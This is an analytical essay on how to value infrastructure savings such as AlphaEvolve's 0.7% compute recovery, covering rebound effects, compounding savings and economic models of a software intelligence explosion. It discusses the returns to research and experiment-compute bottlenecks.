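Live in the Future values Google's servers at $175 billion, takes 0.7% of that to get $1.225 billion, and correctly notes that this is not a yearly saving. It then estimates that the freed capacity generates $400–600 million a year "at Google's revenue-per-compute ratios", but doesn't give those ratios. Even with correct ratios, the estimate would overstate the gain because it counts revenue rather than profit.

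The article also estimates that Google saves 0.7% of its electricity bill, or about $10.5 million. That would be right if Google switched the freed machines off. When Google fills the recovered capacity with more jobs, its machines use slightly more electricity than before, and it saves the electricity that extra machines would have used.

### Engineers' time

A search can save engineers' time even if it saves no compute, so the two savings should be recorded separately. AlphaEvolve took days to tune the Gemini kernel, where engineers would have needed months, but those days are mostly machine time. It isn't clear whether they include the time spent collecting the input shapes and writing the evaluator.

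Suppose an automated search finds a kernel that two engineers would have needed four months to find, and preparing and checking the search takes one engineer two weeks. At $500,000 per engineer per year, the lab saves about $310,000 in wages. If the kernel saves 1% of a $1.2 billion yearly training budget, having it three and a half months sooner is worth another $3.5 million, over ten times the savings in wages.

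If the engineers would have found the kernel anyway, the search's benefit is only those two sums, not the full $12 million a year that the kernel saves.

Wages can also undervalue the time of people who are hard to replace, such as engineers who can write good kernels for Google's chips. If those engineers move on to a project that saves another 1% of training time, their four months are worth far more than their pay. Freeing their time may be the most important benefit of automated optimisation for AI research, but labs publish almost no data on it.

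### A saving measured in days

Labs improve so quickly that a 1% gain is equivalent to only a few days of ordinary progress:

days = 365 × ln(1 + gain) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A fleet that doubles every year gains 0.7% more capacity in 3.7 days. The growth rate for training efficiency, 1.1 in natural logarithms or about threefold a year, comes from Ho and Whitfill's (2025) Epoch AI essay, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. That rate rests on evidence from before the essay, and Ho and Whitfill suggest that progress may have sped up with reasoning models, so the table also includes a faster rate.

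| Gain | Compared with | Yearly growth | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | A fleet that doubles every year | 2× | 3.7 days |
| 0.7% | Google's technical infrastructure, at cost | 1.47× | 6.6 days |
| 0.7% | OpenAI's power capacity in 2025 | 3.2× | 2.2 days |
| 1% | Training efficiency | 3× | 3.3 days |
| 1% | Training efficiency, if progress is faster | 10× | 1.6 days |

The growth rate for Google comes from Alphabet's accounts, which show technical infrastructure in service rising from $203.7 billion to $247.2 billion in the first half of 2026. Newer chips do more work per dollar, so Google's computing capacity probably grew faster than the dollar value did, and the estimate of 6.6 days is probably too high.

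To triple its training efficiency in a year through one-time gains of 1% alone, a lab would need about 110 of them.

A few days can still be worth a lot of money. At $200 billion a year, Alphabet's capital spending comes to about $2 billion over 3.7 days.

The comparison with training efficiency is also only about size. Researchers usually measure training efficiency by how many calculations a model needs to reach a given level of ability. A faster kernel does the same calculations in less time, so it wouldn't change that measure.

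### Why total spending need not fall

When compute becomes cheaper, people use more of it, an effect economists call rebound. The change in spending depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which use rises when the cost falls by 1%. The table shows what happens when the cost of serving each token falls by 20%.

| Elasticity | Use of tokens | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | down 20% |
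| 0.5 | up 12% | down 11% |
| 1 | up 25% | unchanged |
| 1.5 | up 40% | up 12% |

When a fleet has jobs waiting in a queue, rebound is immediate and complete because those jobs use all the freed compute, as with the extra tasks that Google DeepMind (2025) credits to the scheduling rule. Such a saving still counts even though the bill stays the same, but it would be wrong to report it as money saved.

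Alphabet's quarterly capital expenditure rose from $24.0 billion to $51.4 billion in the year to September 2026, despite efficiency gains. This doesn't show that the gains caused the rise, because demand for AI was growing rapidly for other reasons and a 0.7% saving could account for only a tiny part of a doubling. To measure rebound, a company would have to estimate how much compute it would have bought at the old level of efficiency.

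For AI research, the important kind of rebound is a lab using the freed compute to find more savings. Recursive self-improvement is a version of this idea. The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for* reports that Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, called it a key part of the case for investing in AI. Sekhon also admitted that AI revenue doesn't yet support the amount companies are spending.

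### When savings lead to more savings

Say a saving of size s lets a lab find further savings of size k × s, where k is a fraction. Those lead to savings of k² × s, and so on. As long as k is below 1, the total is

total = s ÷ (1 − k)

If s is 1%, the total is 1.1% when k is 0.1, 2% when k is 0.5, and 10% when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, each round of savings is at least as large as the last and the total grows without limit, although in practice something would eventually stop it.

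Live in the Future calls the 1% cut in Gemini's training time AlphaEvolve's "loop gain" and suggests watching whether it rises to 5% or 10%. But the 1% is s, the size of one saving, rather than k. A lab could make a 10% saving that led to no others, or a 0.1% saving that started a long series.

For infrastructure alone, k is probably small. Suppose a lab's searches save a total of 3% of its compute a year. With 1% more compute, divided among the same uses as before, it could run 1% more searches and save about another 0.03% of its compute in a year. That makes k about 0.03 for the first year. It could reach 0.3 over ten years if the searches kept finding as much, but they probably wouldn't, because the easiest savings tend to be found first.

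Infrastructure savings are also limited by the chips' theoretical speed. Training that runs at 50% utilisation can at most double in speed. Better training methods produce the same gain in about seven and a half months, at the threefold yearly rate that Ho and Whitfill use. Savings could therefore compound for long only if AI also improved the training methods, which have no known limit so close.

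### The standard model of research growth

Economists who study this question mostly use a model that Charles Jones developed for whole economies. Ho and Whitfill apply it to AI software:

growth rate of A = constant × F^λ ÷ A^β

A is software efficiency, such as how much capability a lab gets from a given amount of training compute. F is research input, which combines work by people, work by AI and compute for experiments. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort, since twice as many researchers rarely make progress twice as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as the software improves.

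The model's central quantity is the returns to research, r = λ ÷ β. If research input doubles and stays at that level, efficiency eventually rises by a factor of 2^r, so it doubles when r is 1 and quadruples when r is 2.

If AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so F rises in proportion to A. If r is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for ideas getting harder to find, and each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. People call this a software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

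In this case r plays the same role as k in the formula for repeated savings. A change that lets the same chips run 1% more AI researchers eventually produces an increase of 1% ÷ (1 − r), which is 4% if r is 0.75.

An r slightly above 1 wouldn't necessarily produce a sudden change. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes 93% as long as the last. If the first took eight months, the tenth would take more than four months. Ho and Whitfill point out that r mainly determines what happens in the long run.

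### Estimates of the returns to research

Ho and Whitfill estimate r in two ways. When they measure research input by the number of published papers, their central estimates are above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but the uncertainty is very wide.

Their other method uses OpenAI's staff and computing budget. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, then

r = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research input

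They put annual growth, in natural log units, at 1.1 for efficiency, 1.3 for compute spending and 0.85 for staff. They give compute a weight of 0.67, roughly its share of research spending, and staff a weight of 0.33. Research input then grows at about 1.15 a year, and dividing efficiency growth by that gives an r of about 0.96.

This estimate is too close to 1 to settle whether savings compound. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year instead of threefold, the same calculation would give an r of 2.0. The inputs are also doubtful. OpenAI's researchers use ideas from universities and other companies, and Ho and Whitfill think counting this outside research might raise r, because it has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's own.

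Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, are more confident that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. A follow-up paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, guesses that such an explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one. A year of progress means a year at recent rates, including gains from extra compute.

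*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a review published in September 2026, concludes that diminishing returns probably wouldn't prevent an explosion, but warns that this finding depends on limited data and simplified models.

### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

Much of the remaining disagreement is about compute for experiments. Better software can give a lab more AI researchers without any new chips, but each of them needs chips to test ideas.

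Even a moderate compute bottleneck can greatly weaken the feedback. Ho and Whitfill consider a case in which extra labour still helps when experiment compute is fixed, but only in proportion to labour's weight of about one third. This divides r by three, from 0.96 to about 0.32. A 1% increase in AI research labour would then eventually grow to about 1.5%, compared with about 25% without the bottleneck. The feedback would accelerate despite the bottleneck only if efficiency had grown about thirtyfold a year over the period they studied.

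The bottleneck could also be much tighter or much looser, depending on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily labour can replace compute. The table shows what a thousandfold increase in research labour would achieve if experiment compute stayed the same and had a weight of two thirds.

| σ | Meaning | Research input multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Labour and compute work only in fixed proportions | 1 |
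| 0.5 | Labour is a poor replacement for compute | 1.5 |
| 1 | The moderate case above | 10 |
| Infinite | Labour can fully replace compute | 334 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on AI companies and got opposite results from two models. In their baseline model, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so limited compute wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion. In the other model, which accounts for frontier experiments needing more and more compute, σ is close to zero.

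Whether savings compound depends mainly on whether researchers can test new ideas on small models. A lab with a million GPU-hours can run 1,000 experiments of 1,000 GPU-hours each. If its largest models become ten times as big and each experiment then needs ten times the compute, it can run only 100. If small experiments remain reliable, it can still run 1,000, and better software may let it run more.

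Eth and Davidson accept that costly experiments and months-long training runs could slow progress, but they identify possible workarounds. The 2026 review calls the evidence mixed. The limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs grow, but nobody knows whether they do.

The result also depends on labour's weight. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which models technological progress in general, uses 0.7 because wages make up about 70% of research spending in US data. With that weight and σ at 1, a thousandfold increase in labour multiplies research input by about 126 instead of 10. A lower weight seems more appropriate for AI labs, which spend a much larger share of their research budgets on compute.

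Besides a fixed stock of chips, an automated lab could be slowed by the time experiments take and by the need to make some discoveries before others. Ho and Whitfill note that the Jones model has no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so it predicts almost instant progress with enough researchers. They conclude that experiments would now teach us more than further modelling. Their proposals include giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to measure how much they discover, and testing how often methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

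### What a published saving can tell us about the model

A saving like Google's 0.7% is evidence about only a few of these quantities. It is almost no help in estimating r, which depends on how quickly efficiency grows as research input grows, because a single saving with no record of the work behind it gives neither growth rate. Even a measured doubling of a lab's overall pace, such as METR reported for Anthropic, is consistent with r above or below 1.

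*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) distinguishes two ways better technology raises research output. It lets each unit of compute do more AI research, and it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. AlphaEvolve's savings are evidence of greater efficiency, but they don't show that the share of human-only tasks is shrinking. That share matters a great deal because the tasks in the paper's model are complements. If people must still do a fifth of the work and nothing can replace it, even unlimited AI labour can make research at most five times as fast.

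The paper leaves out experiment compute, where infrastructure savings could contribute most. If every experiment used 1% less compute, the effect would be the same as having 1% more compute for experiments. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of 0.67, that raises research input by about 0.67%. The Gemini kernel could have this effect if researchers also use it in their experiments. The scheduling rule probably has less effect, because the shortage of AI chips limits most AI experiments.

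Labs could learn much more from a series of savings than from a single one. If ten equally expensive searches of the same kind found savings of 1%, then 0.8%, then 0.64% and so on, the pattern would show how quickly good ideas run out. The total would never exceed about 5% if this pattern continued. If later searches found as much as earlier ones, or more, that would be evidence of compounding, unless the lab had increased its budget or bought a better model. The lab could check this by logging the saving, cost and model used for each search.
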